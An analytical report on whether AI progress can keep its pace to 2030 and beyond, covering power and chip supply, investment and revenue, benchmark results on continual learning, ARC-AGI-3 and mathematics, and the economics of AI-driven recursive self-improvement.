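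In a 2025 forecast with the Electric Power Research Institute, Epoch AI expected the largest single training runs to draw 4 to 16 GW in 2030. It calculated the growth in power by dividing the growth in training compute by the growth in chip efficiency and in run length. For example, if compute grows 4.5-fold a year, efficiency 1.4-fold and run length 1.15-fold, power grows 4.5 / (1.4 × 1.15), or 2.8-fold. Epoch did not model whether anyone could supply that much electricity.

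The site Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, has about 1.1 GW of capacity, according to Epoch AI. If the capacity of the largest site keeps doubling every ten months from there, it will reach 4 GW by early 2028 and 16 GW during 2029. Developers can also combine several sites, so the forecast range still looks attainable.

The grid is harder to expand than the sites. In 2024, Epoch reported that US transmission lines typically took about ten years to complete, new power plants waited an average of five years for a grid connection, and transformers could take two years to arrive. Developers can avoid some of these delays by generating their own power. Epoch AI's *AI Supercomputers* reports that Colossus relied on mobile generators because the local grid could not supply it. Gas and solar plants take less than two years to build, and Epoch calculated that by 2030 powering the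 chips this way would cost about 40% as much as the chips. A developer that can afford the chips can probably afford the electricity, so the greater risk is delay. Portfolio's *A Big Tech nem lassít az AI-adatközpontokkal* (2026) reports that Microsoft invested $45.2 billion in one quarter instead of the expected $50 billion because outside suppliers delivered capacity late.

Epoch also forecast in 2025 that more than 100 GW of AI capacity worldwide was plausible by 2030. AI chips required over 10 GW in January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). A tenfold increase in power over five years, with efficiency improving 40% a year, would let total computing grow about 2.2-fold a year. That is slightly below the current pace, so electricity could slow the growth of compute before 2030 without stopping it.

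### Longer waits for larger projects

As projects get bigger, developers can no longer rent or buy what they need and have to wait for others to build it. Epoch AI estimated these waits in 2025:

| Investment in compute | What it requires | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Renting chips | Almost none |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Buying chips | About 6 months |
| $3 billion | Building a data centre | 1–2 years |
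| $10–30 billion | Building a very large data centre and a power plant | 2–3 years |
| $30 billion | Upgrading a chip factory | 2 years |
| $300 billion | Building a new chip factory | 4–5 years |

If investors wait for each project's results before funding the next, and each project is ten times larger than the last, investment grows 3.2-fold a year with a two-year wait, 2.2-fold with a three-year wait, and 1.6-fold with a five-year wait.

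Some projects have beaten these estimates. xAI built the first phase of Colossus in 122 days, and Epoch AI (2025) found that gigawatt-scale data centres can take two years or less. Developers can apply for permits before they have funding. New chip factories are harder to speed up, because they need specialised equipment and trained staff as well as a building. Long lead times therefore matter more for growth after 2030 than for sites already under construction.

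### Why training runs will stop getting longer

Frontier developers have increased training compute partly by letting runs last longer, by about 1.4 times a year since 2020. A long run has a hidden cost, because a developer that started later could use better chips and algorithms. Epoch AI puts these improvements at 1.35-fold and 3-fold a year, or 4.05-fold together. If the release date is fixed and the developer can't upgrade during the run, a run of L years achieves effective compute in proportion to

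L × 4.05^(−L)

The first factor grows with the length of the run, while the second shrinks because a longer run has to start earlier, with older technology. The product is largest when L = 1/ln(4.05), which is 0.715 years, or 8.6 months. A twelve-month run would achieve only 6% less, but an eighteen-month run would achieve 30% less.

In 2025, Epoch estimated that training runs would reach this length around May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029. If compute grows 4.5-fold a year and longer runs account for a factor of 1.4 of that, growth would fall to 3.2-fold a year once runs stop getting longer. Developers could avoid the drop by adding chips faster.

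If algorithms improved tenfold a year instead of threefold, the best length for a training run would fall further, to 4.6 months. Faster progress would therefore reduce the compute used in each run, because the runs would be shorter.

### The frontier developers' share of the world's chips

A few developers can increase their computing power faster than the chip industry grows only while other users have chips to give up. In May 2026, Epoch estimated that OpenAI and Anthropic together had used 15–20% of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025. With xAI and the frontier teams at Google and Meta included, the total was probably still under half. The rest served cloud customers, smaller AI developers, and uses such as choosing advertisements and social media posts.

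Epoch illustrated the limit with two developers that together hold 20% of the world's compute. If they quadruple their compute each year while the world's total triples, their share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. If the world's total grows only 2.5-fold a year, as in the October figures, their share doubles in 18 months and reaches 80% after three years, around mid-2029.

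After that, the leading developers' compute can grow only about as fast as total chip supply. If growth in the compute used for training runs fell from 4.5-fold to 2.5-fold a year, a tenfold increase would take 30 months instead of 18. Developers could delay this slowdown by devoting more of their compute to training, but that would leave less for customers and experiments.

Epoch does not expect progress to stop abruptly when this happens. If sales stayed at their 2026 level, the world's stock of computing power would still grow about 3.5-fold between the end of 2026 and the end of 2030, assuming few chips wear out.

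### Spending and revenue in 2026

Much of the money for construction comes from Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Google's parent company, Alphabet. Their capital expenditure (spending on long-lived assets such as data centres) reached $207 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $113 billion a year earlier, according to Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026). Their plans imply close to $750 billion for the whole year.

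Alphabet, Meta and Amazon together now spend more cash than their businesses generate. Finance.ua's *Техногіганти втратили $900 млрд капіталізації через ШІ* reports that their combined free cash flow was minus $45.2 billion in the quarter, compared with plus $36.4 billion a year earlier. Microsoft's was still positive, at $18.6 billion.

Revenue is growing quickly too. Google's cloud revenue rose 103% in a year to $30.7 billion a quarter, and Amazon's rose 39% to $46 billion. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $47 billion in May 2026.

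Anthropic's updated stock market filing gives quarterly revenue of $17 billion and computing costs of $17.5 billion, Portfolio reports. Epoch AI puts the company's third-quarter spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion, so the two cost figures probably count different things. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) explains that every new customer adds to the computing bill, and that developers often have to buy capacity before they know how much demand there will be. They reduce their margins if they buy too much and lose customers to competitors if they buy too little.

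### Whether investors will keep paying

The best evidence that funding will continue is that lenders have already backed a developer whose planned spending far exceeded its revenue. Anthropic announced $50 billion of infrastructure in November 2025, when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt for the project.

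Of this, $34.5 billion is for more than 1 GW of Google's TPU chips. A separate company borrows the money in stages, buys the chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. If Anthropic stops paying, the chip supplier Broadcom covers most of the losses on $30 billion of the debt. The largest part of this protected debt pays 5.75% interest, while the unprotected $4.5 billion pays 8.5%. Another $15.2 billion pays for five data centres, and Google guarantees part of the rent.

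These investors did not wait for one stage to succeed before funding the next, which weakens the argument about long waits. Broadcom and its partners want to finance more than 20 GW in this way by 2028. At the same price per gigawatt, the chips alone would cost up to $690 billion.

Customers also want more computing than they can get. In May 2026, Epoch found that demand for tokens was growing much faster than the capacity to generate them. In 2024, Epoch suggested that investors might be convinced to invest more if a model such as GPT-5 brought in over $20 billion in its first year. Six months after GPT-5's release, OpenAI's total revenue was running at more than $25 billion a year.

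However, Anthropic's deals are weaker evidence of lenders' confidence in AI developers than their size suggests, because Broadcom's protection covered 87% of the chip debt. Google, which backs the data centres, itself had negative cash flow in the third quarter. Anthropic has also committed nearly $900 billion to future computing and infrastructure, about 13 times its annualised revenue at the time of the filing. If its growth slowed sharply, its suppliers and lenders would lose money too, and might then refuse to finance other developers.

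Investors have become more cautious. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft lost a combined $900 billion in market value on the day after their third-quarter results. Companies can keep building when their share prices fall, but raising money by selling new shares becomes more expensive. In July 2026, the rating agency Moody's warned that investment plans could threaten the credit quality of six large AI spenders, according to The Daily Upside's *Meta, Microsoft and Amazon Test Limits of Investor Appetite for AI Spending*. The bank UBS said that investors had little information about spending beyond 2027.

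Spending in 2027 looks affordable. Bank of America forecast in November 2026 that the largest data centre companies could invest up to $1.163 trillion in 2027, $163 billion more than their own cash would cover, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema*. Five of these companies raised more than that shortfall in the first nine months of 2026, when they issued $218 billion of bonds. Amazon and Alphabet both expect to invest considerably more in 2027 than in 2026.

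### What growth to 2030 and 2036 would cost

In May 2026, Epoch expected AI investment to approach $1 trillion a year during 2026, almost 1% of world output. The table below assumes that investment reaches 1% of world output in 2027, or about $1.2 trillion, that the world economy grows 5% a year in dollars, and that each dollar buys 30% more computing every year.

| Yearly growth in computing bought | Yearly growth in spending | Share of world output in 2030 | Share of world output in 2036 |
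|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4-fold | 5% | 1% | 1% |
| 1.6-fold | 23% | 1.6% | 4% |
| 2.2-fold | 70% | 4% | 76% |
| 2.5-fold | 92% | 6% | more than 100% |
| 4-fold | 208% | 25% | more than 100% |

The pace of 2024 to 2026 could continue until 2030 only if AI became one of the largest industries in the world. Growth of 2.5-fold a year would bring investment to about $8.5 trillion in 2030. Epoch AI put the pay of all the world's workers at about $60 trillion in 2024, so AI would have to earn the equivalent of a seventh of that to cover the investment. Faster improvement in chips would help. Epoch finds that Nvidia's GB300 delivers about 37 times as much performance per dollar as its P100 did in 2016, or roughly 1.5-fold more each year. At that rate, the share needed in 2030 falls from 6% to 4%.

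Less ambitious forecasts imply a slowdown. The Information reports that meeting the 156 GW of data centre demand McKinsey projects for 2030 could cost nearly $7 trillion. On the 1.6-fold path, investment from 2027 to 2030 totals about $6.7 trillion.

Even at the 70% annual growth of recent years, spending would reach three-quarters of world output by 2036. Sustaining that would require AI that replaces most human labour, which Epoch says could speed up economic growth tenfold or more in standard economic models. Without such AI, the growth of compute has to slow towards 1.4 to 1.6 times a year at some point before 2036, even if every chip factory and power station is finished on time.

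## Whether AI systems are gaining the abilities they lacked

If compute grows more slowly, progress will depend more on whether current systems lack abilities that compute alone can't supply. Critics most often name the abilities to retain what is learned after training, learn quickly in unfamiliar settings, work reliably on long tasks, and come up with original ideas. By November 2026, the best systems had beaten ordinary people at learning unfamiliar games and had helped settle famous problems in mathematics. Evidence of progress on retaining new learning, and on reliability in real work, is much weaker.

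### Continual learning

Catastrophic forgetting, the loss of old skills during new training, happens because the same weights serve many skills. For example, a network might multiply each of two inputs by its own weight and add the results. Both weights start at 1, so the inputs 1 and 1 give 2, the right answer to an old problem. A new problem has the inputs 1 and 0 and the right answer 3. Because the second input is 0, training changes only the first weight, from 1 to 3. The network now solves the new problem but answers 4 to the old one.

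Weights of 3 and −1 would solve both problems, and training on both together would find them. The network can hold both skills, but it loses the old one because only errors on the new problem guide the training. Researchers measure this forgetting by training a network on a series of tasks and then retesting it on the earlier ones. Mixing old examples with the new ones usually helps, but for a frontier model that means repeating part of an expensive training process at every update.

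Developers mostly work around the problem. They let a model store notes and reread the record of its work in a long context, and they periodically train a new version on newer data. Retraining is slow. As of 29 October 2026, the latest published knowledge cutoff among the models tested for Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) was June, so those models had learned nothing from the previous four months.

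Better storage can greatly improve a model's performance without changing its weights. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes an example from a benchmark of puzzle games that come without instructions. The benchmark's official software discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The software also deleted the oldest messages once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced deletion with compaction, in which the model summarises a long history and continues from the summary. The score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote a sixth as much text.

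Much of what looked like an inability to learn was therefore due to lost memory. But the experiment covers single games, not months of work. A summary can leave out something that matters later, and some skills are hard to put into words. If the notes don't carry over between games, the model starts each one without anything it learned in earlier games.

People also learn some skills from far less experience than AI systems do. A writer for Transformer needed 50 hours of supervised driving to qualify for a licence in Florida, while Waymo's self-driving system has covered more than 200 million miles. At 30 miles an hour, 50 hours is 1,500 miles, so the system has driven about 130,000 times as far. This ratio exaggerates the gap, because a teenager has already spent years learning to see and move, and Waymo's total isn't the minimum its system needed to learn.

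So far, adding components to models has narrowed this gap more than scaling them up has. Cursor frequently updates its autocomplete model, which shows that a developer can keep changing a model's weights while people use it, at least for a narrow task. A sceptic can still argue that none of these substitutes makes a model better at the work itself, as an employee becomes during a first year on the job.

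### Learning an unfamiliar environment

ARC-AGI-3 measures how much experience a system needs to learn something new. In each of its games, the player has to discover the controls, the rules and the goal. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, tested about 500 members of the public. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions among those who completed it. A system that needs more actions gets a lower score.

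The best model scored 0.5% on ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, according to ARC Prize's paper on the benchmark. GPT-5.6 Sol later scored 7.8%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two best scores for September's GPT-6 Astra, 62.7% and 99.9%, on the same set of games.

The difference comes from the harness, the software that connects a model to a task. With the standard harness, the model keeps only the visible notes it writes for itself. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves its hidden reasoning between moves and compacts long histories, the two features OpenAI had tested on Sol. ARC Prize ran both at six levels of reasoning effort:

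| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Cost | Provider Adapter | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

Memory mattered more than reasoning effort. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra with good memory and no extra reasoning beat Astra with poor memory and maximum reasoning by 34 points. The article also corrects a widely shared comparison between Astra's 99.9% and Sol's 7.8%, which came from different harnesses. On the standard harness, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra 62.7%, so the model itself had also improved substantially.

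An older model may have needed only better support. Strands Agents claims that its open-source harness raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30.16% to 99.95%. But this is a vendor's claim about its own product, and added tools can do part of the work that the test is meant to measure.

With the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected people to keep using fewer actions than machines even after machines could finish the games. It now finds that frontier models generally play about as efficiently as people do once the models have worked out the rules.

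Astra recorded objects, positions and rules in its notes, using its own shorthand. In a separate test with a code interpreter, it wrote small programs for each game. For a maze with guards, it began with a route finder, added rules for combat and moving patrols, and wrote a program to check its predictions against what happened. In these games, Astra built something that worked like the world model LeCun says language models lack, although the worlds were tiny.

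Critics can still point to the benchmark's limits. ARC Prize says that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike the real world, and it doesn't claim that Astra is AGI. Developers can also practise on 25 public games, so the hidden games, though new, may be the same kind of task. It is unclear from the scores whether larger training runs or game-like practice produced the gains on the standard harness. Even so, the gains show that poor scores in early 2026 were not evidence of a lasting barrier.

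### Reliability

In a puzzle game, a wrong move usually costs a few actions. In a month-long project, one unnoticed mistake can spoil everything built on it. The simplest model of this assumes that a system has the same chance of a fatal mistake in every minute of work:

chance of success = e^(−rt)

Here t is the task's length and r is the rate of fatal mistakes. Success falls to 80% when rt is 0.223 and to 50% when rt is 0.693, so the 50% time horizon should be 3.1 times as long as the 80% horizon. A system with a 16-hour horizon at 50% success could manage only tasks of up to 14 minutes at 99% success.

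The ratio was 5.5 for GPT-5 at its release. The estimates given earlier imply a ratio of about 4 in March 2026 and 8 in October on OpenAI's own research tasks. A ratio above 3.1 means task length explains only some of the failures. Some tasks probably need something the system can't do at all. If more than a fifth of tasks did, the system could not reach 80% success at any task length.

Self-correction can help a great deal when mistakes are scattered and visible. Suppose a task has 100 steps and the system gets each one wrong 1% of the time:

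| What the system does about mistakes | Share of steps left wrong | Success on the whole task |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1% | 37% |
| Fixes half of them | 0.5% | 61% |
| Fixes 80% of them | 0.2% | 82% |
| Fixes 80% but spoils one correct step in 200 | 0.7% | 50% |

Fixing 80% of mistakes makes the horizon five times as long at any given success rate, even if the system's first attempts are no more accurate. But bad corrections can easily undo this benefit, as the last row shows. Sutskever gives an example of such a correction, in which a model brings back an old bug while fixing a new one.

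Another remedy is to run the system several times. If each attempt has a 35% chance of success, four independent attempts have an 82% chance of at least one success. This works only if something can identify the successful attempt and if the failures are independent, which they may not be, because an agent that misunderstood the request will probably misunderstand it again.

The 80% horizon has risen steeply on METR's tests, but it barely moved in seven months on OpenAI's real research tasks. Better models seem to be closing the gap where tasks are well specified and results are easy to check, but hardly at all in messier work. Sceptics have a stronger case on messy work than on unfamiliar games, though seven months of results from one company can't establish a long-run trend.

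### Original ideas on open problems

Open mathematical problems are a good test of originality, because a model can't have memorised a solution that nobody has found. But a problem listed as open may already have been solved. In October 2025, an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, the model had only found published solutions that Thomas Bloom, who catalogues the problems, didn't know about.

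Seven months later, OpenAI (2026) announced a real result. One of its models had disproved a 1946 conjecture about how many pairs among a given number of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* reports that Melanie Wood and other mathematicians then found very similar ideas in earlier work that the model hadn't credited.

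Epoch AI then set up a fixed test of 68 important and difficult problems, which Bloom chose from the 652 in his catalogue that were still unsolved in August 2026. Each model gets one attempt per problem, with $300 of computing and 72 hours, and must write a proof or disproof in Lean. In the first results, from Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), GPT-6 Astra solved two problems and the other four models solved none.

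Further attempts with larger budgets brought the number of problems Astra had solved to five. It succeeded in 14 of 20 attempts on those five problems and failed in all 172 attempts on the others. The first figure is inflated because it includes only problems Astra solved at least once, but the contrast still suggests that a few more tries would not fix most of the failures. The attempts cost more than $220,000 in total, or about $44,000 per solved problem, although no successful attempt cost more than $1,384.

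The test is harder than ordinary mathematics because proofs must be written in Lean. The proof about unit distances took 18 pages in English and 1.2 million lines in Lean, mainly because Lean's library lacked a deep result that the paper could cite.

By 29 October, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, and a release by OpenAI accounted for many of them. Epoch includes every solution in that total, whatever it cost and whoever found it, so the total doesn't show that the score under Epoch's rules rose from 3% to 25%.

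### What OpenAI's manuscripts establish

On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 groups of results from an unreleased model. OpenAI had given the model roughly 4,000 problems, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. If each group answers one problem, the model solved about 9% of them, not counting solutions that OpenAI judged too minor to publish. An average result took as much computing as about three hours of reasoning by ChatGPT Pro.

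About 42% of the main results in OpenAI's 722 mathematics manuscripts had Lean proofs, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts within a day, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A sign error had invalidated an argument in one and affected the other two. OpenAI also revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects that most of the results are correct or can be repaired, but that some proofs contain errors, possibly serious ones. He also wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve.

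Lean confirms that a proof establishes the statement in the code, but people still have to judge whether that statement matches the claim. Researchers led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean code for OpenAI's September result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluids, didn't match the accompanying paper. Hansen thinks the code does contain a valid solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026).

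OpenAI also announced that it had proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics behind particle physics. Such a proof would solve part of a Millennium Prize problem. But a blog post, *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, argues that the problem's official description expressly excludes the weak kind of existence that OpenAI proved.

### The Riemann hypothesis and the origin of ideas

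On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean code. A day later, the communities that maintain Lean and its mathematical library declared full confidence in it. The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that dozens of people had compiled the code, two tools had confirmed that it proves the right statement, and several independent checkers had accepted the proof. In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Sutherland (2026) found that all 175,187 files compiled without error and that the main theorems used only Lean's three standard axioms.

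Alpöge and Claude both contributed to the proof. Alpöge started from a 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler area of mathematics. That proof uses a calculus technique that doesn't work for whole numbers, and Alpöge says he found a chain of transformations to replace it. Claude worked out how long the chain had to be and supplied other crucial steps, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*. Alpöge admits he isn't yet expert in those parts. A machine-written draft in ordinary language is more than 250,000 pages long.

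Sceptics can accept all this and still deny that models have original ideas. Scientific American reports that a key step in one of Astra's results combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019, and attributes the success to superhuman patience rather than a profound leap. Andreas Thom, who co-wrote the 2019 paper, called the result "creative and at the same time elementary". But human mathematicians also build new proofs from existing ideas, and more computing power can let a model work on a problem for longer. The abstraction barrier is about inventing new concepts, which is harder, and people can't tell whether a proof contains a new concept until they have understood it.

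Choosing a question worth answering is also part of research. Several mathematicians suspect that OpenAI's model posed some of its own problems, because those problems are so specific or contradict what experts believed. The company didn't answer Scientific American's question about this, so it is unknown how much the model contributed.

In mathematics, AI systems are quickly gaining the abilities they lacked, through better models combined with an automatic checker. These results don't show that the same is true in sciences that depend on experiments.

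## Whether research gets harder faster than AI can help

AI systems that can help settle open problems in mathematics can presumably help with AI research too. If better models speed up the search for better algorithms, progress could stay fast even when compute grows more slowly. But in most fields each advance takes more research than the one before, so AI's help might only offset the growing difficulty.

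### Ideas that get harder to find

The best-known example of research getting harder is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues calculated in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that keeping up this pace took about 18 times as many researchers in the mid-2010s as in the early 1970s, which means research effort doubled roughly every ten years. Across the whole economy, research productivity halves about every thirteen years, according to figures cited in *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion* (Lu, Bao and colleagues, 2026).

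Economists describe this pattern with a growth model that Charles Jones published in 1995, a version of which Whitfill, Snodin and Becker used in their forecast of a compute slowdown. In its general form, the growth of algorithmic efficiency, A, depends on all research effort, R, and not only on experimental compute:

growth rate of A = k × R^λ / A^β

As before, λ measures how much extra effort helps, and β measures how quickly improvements get harder. If both are 1, each doubling of efficiency halves its growth rate unless effort doubles as well. Suppose efficiency is growing threefold a year when research effort stops growing. Five years later, efficiency would be 6.5 times its starting level. If effort had kept growing fast enough to sustain the threefold rate, efficiency would be 243 times its starting level.

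### When AI's help would sustain itself

AI adds a feedback loop to this model. Better algorithms produce more capable AI systems, which add to the research effort that produces better algorithms. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) works out how strong the loop must be for AI progress to keep accelerating with no growth in outside inputs such as staff and chips.

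They measure each link in the loop by its elasticity, the percentage change in an output when an input rises by 1%. The condition is that three terms multiply to more than 1:

return to research × response of research effort to capability × response of capability to algorithmic efficiency > 1

The return to research is how fast algorithms improve relative to how fast research effort grows, or λ/β in the Jones model. The middle term is how much more research a company gets done when its models become more capable. The last term is how much more capable a model becomes when its algorithms improve but its training compute stays the same.

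If the product is 0.5, a 1% improvement in algorithms eventually leads to a further 0.5%, then 0.25%, and so on, for a total of 2%. If the product is above 1, each round of improvement is larger than the last. Even if AI systems did all the research, progress could still slow down if the problems got harder faster than the systems improved.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the terms using the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) to measure capability. They put the return to research at 1, because algorithmic efficiency has roughly tripled each year, as have staff and experimental compute. The return for Moore's law is about 5, because transistor counts doubled every two years while research effort doubled every ten. By this measure, AI algorithms have been much harder to improve than chips.

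The last term is about 6.5, so ten times the effective compute adds about 15 points to a model's ECI score. The condition then becomes 1 × 6.5 × the middle term > 1, so the middle term must exceed 0.15, which means one extra ECI point would have to make a company's research about 15% more productive.

Nobody has measured that effect directly. Cunningham and colleagues base a rough estimate on a survey in which Anthropic's engineers said that Claude made them four times as productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown any benefit from AI. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, compounded. A rate of 15% a point would require a gain of more than ninefold, and Cunningham and colleagues think even fourfold is very likely too high.

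The difference between 9% and 15% matters a great deal if outside inputs stop growing. The table shows the model's results for that case, starting from threefold annual growth in algorithmic efficiency.

| Extra research effort per ECI point | Algorithmic efficiency after five years |
|---|---|
| None | 6.5 times the starting level |
| 9% | about 17 times |
| 15% (the threshold) | about 243 times |
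| 20% | infinite after three years |

The last row is impossible, and in practice some limit that the model leaves out would constrain growth. Genewein and colleagues note that such growth in finite systems typically flattens into an S-curve long before it becomes infinite, though nobody knows at what point this would happen in AI research.

AI can still speed up research when the loop is below the threshold. At 9% a point, the three terms multiply to just under 0.6, so any improvement from outside the loop eventually grows to about 2.4 times its original size. But progress then depends on outside inputs, and slower growth in compute would slow progress.

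The 9% is also an average over a period in which AI was becoming more useful for research. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic employees who used its most capable internal model in autumn 2026 said they were about 12 times as productive as without AI. That was double what staff had reported a few months earlier. This doubling meets the 15% threshold only if the newer model is at most five ECI points better than the older one. If Anthropic used to gain 15 points a year and now gains 1.9 times as many, it gains 7 to 10 points in three to four months. The return would then be 8% to 10% a point, about the same as the 9% average, although this estimate rests on informal polls.

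### Why estimates of algorithmic progress differ

The 15% threshold depends on how fast algorithms have been improving. If they have improved faster for the same growth in effort, the return to research is higher and the loop needs less help from AI. The next table recalculates the threshold using estimates of this rate collected by Cunningham and colleagues and one cited by Genewein and colleagues, assuming research effort triples every year.

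| What researchers measured | Yearly gain in efficiency | Threshold per ECI point |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining of small models | 1.5 times | 42% |
| Pretraining at frontier scale | 2.5 times | 18% |
| Pretraining, 2024 estimate | 3 times | 15% |
| All stages of training, 2025 estimate | 3.5 times | 13% |
| Benchmark scores of modern models | 6 times | 9% |
| All stages of training, 2026 estimate | 10 times | 7% |

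At the top of this range, a return of 9% would be enough for self-sustaining acceleration. But research effort may now be more than tripling each year. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute spent on running coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. If total effort grew fivefold a year and efficiency still only tripled, the required return would rise to 23%. So the finding that the loop is too weak is much less certain than the two percentages make it seem.

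The estimates differ partly because researchers attribute to algorithms any gain that added compute doesn't explain, so any error in the compute figures distorts the estimate. If outsiders don't know that a developer has tripled its training compute, they will mistake a threefold gain in efficiency for a ninefold one. Public compute figures are especially uncertain for models released since 2024.

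The estimates also cover different things. The compute needed to match GPT-2's pretraining error fell about 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or 2.5-fold a year, but that figure excludes the gains from reinforcement learning and longer reasoning. Some estimates include the effect of better data. The researcher Beren Millidge argued in 2025 that most of what is called algorithmic progress comes from better data. If so, some of those gains may not be repeatable, since a developer can remove bad text from its training data only once.

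The rate of improvement also depends on the scale of the models. Gundlach and colleagues inferred that most past gains depended on growing compute. They found that pretraining efficiency improved 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold a year at the frontier. Over five years, those rates compound to gains of about 8-fold and 98-fold.

As an extreme example, suppose a model's capability is its training compute multiplied by the smaller of its algorithmic efficiency and its training compute. With 100 units of compute, raising efficiency from 10 to 100 raises capability from 1,000 to 10,000. Raising efficiency further, to 1,000, adds nothing until the developer gets more compute. Automated researchers could then discover excellent algorithms that developers lack the compute to benefit from.

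Cunningham and colleagues reply that researchers may have found algorithms that suit large training runs because they expected budgets to keep growing. If compute stopped growing, researchers would have more reason to look for methods that get more out of small runs, as university groups already do. This is plausible, but no one has tested whether small-scale methods could improve as quickly as large-scale ones.

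### Whether experiments limit automated research

An AI system can propose an idea and write the code for it in minutes, but testing a new training method still takes chips and time. Whitfill and Wu's two estimates of how easily researchers and compute can substitute for each other have opposite implications for whether more AI labour would speed up research. If labour and compute start out equally important, and AI increases research labour tenfold while compute stays the same, research effort rises 4.6-fold with an elasticity of substitution of 2.58 but doesn't rise at all with an elasticity of zero.

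Cunningham and colleagues call the evidence inconclusive. They suggest that developers settle the question by randomly assigning teams different amounts of labour and experimental compute, perhaps using AI agents instead of extra staff to save money. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

*R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a model that falls between the two estimates. Its formula, taken from Ryan Greenblatt, makes software progress proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. Ten times the labour with the same compute then gives 3.5 times the progress, and ten times both gives ten times the progress.

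Tadepalli uses this model to question METR's estimate that AI caused about 80% of the recent acceleration at Anthropic. METR had ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but experiments also use compute. When AI makes researchers more productive, a company has a strong incentive to buy more compute to test their ideas. He calculates that counting this extra compute cuts AI's share of the acceleration to less than half. This is roughly because, in the formula, labour accounts for 55% of the combined gain if compute grows in proportion to AI's help, and 55% of METR's 80% is 44%.

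A defender of METR's figure could argue that Anthropic bought the extra compute because AI had made compute more valuable. But another acceleration of the same kind would need still more chips, which makes it harder for AI research to keep up its pace if compute growth slows.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Outsiders can't check this finding because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, as *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (thezvi) points out.

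### How one neglected component ends a spurt

AI may speed up some parts of research and leave others almost unchanged. Cunningham and colleagues consider a training process with two necessary parts whose compute costs add up. If A1 and A2 are the efficiencies of the parts, overall efficiency A follows from

1/A = 1/A1 + 1/A2

Suppose both parts start at 2, so that A is 1, and AI improves only the second part.

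| A1 | A2 | Overall efficiency A | Second part's share of the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.00 | 50% |
| 2 | 4 | 1.33 | 33% |
| 2 | 20 | 1.82 | 9% |
| 2 | 200 | 1.98 | 1% |

A hundredfold improvement in half of the process doesn't quite double overall efficiency. Efficiency usually triples each year, so a doubling equals only about seven and a half months of ordinary progress. If AI could improve the parts that make up 90% of the cost, efficiency would rise at most tenfold, which equals about two years of ordinary progress.

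Individual components can also reach a limit. If a program already uses half of a chip's theoretical speed, research can make it at most twice as fast on that chip. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results take few resources to check, such as making trained models cheaper to run, and less with new network designs, which need large experiments to test.

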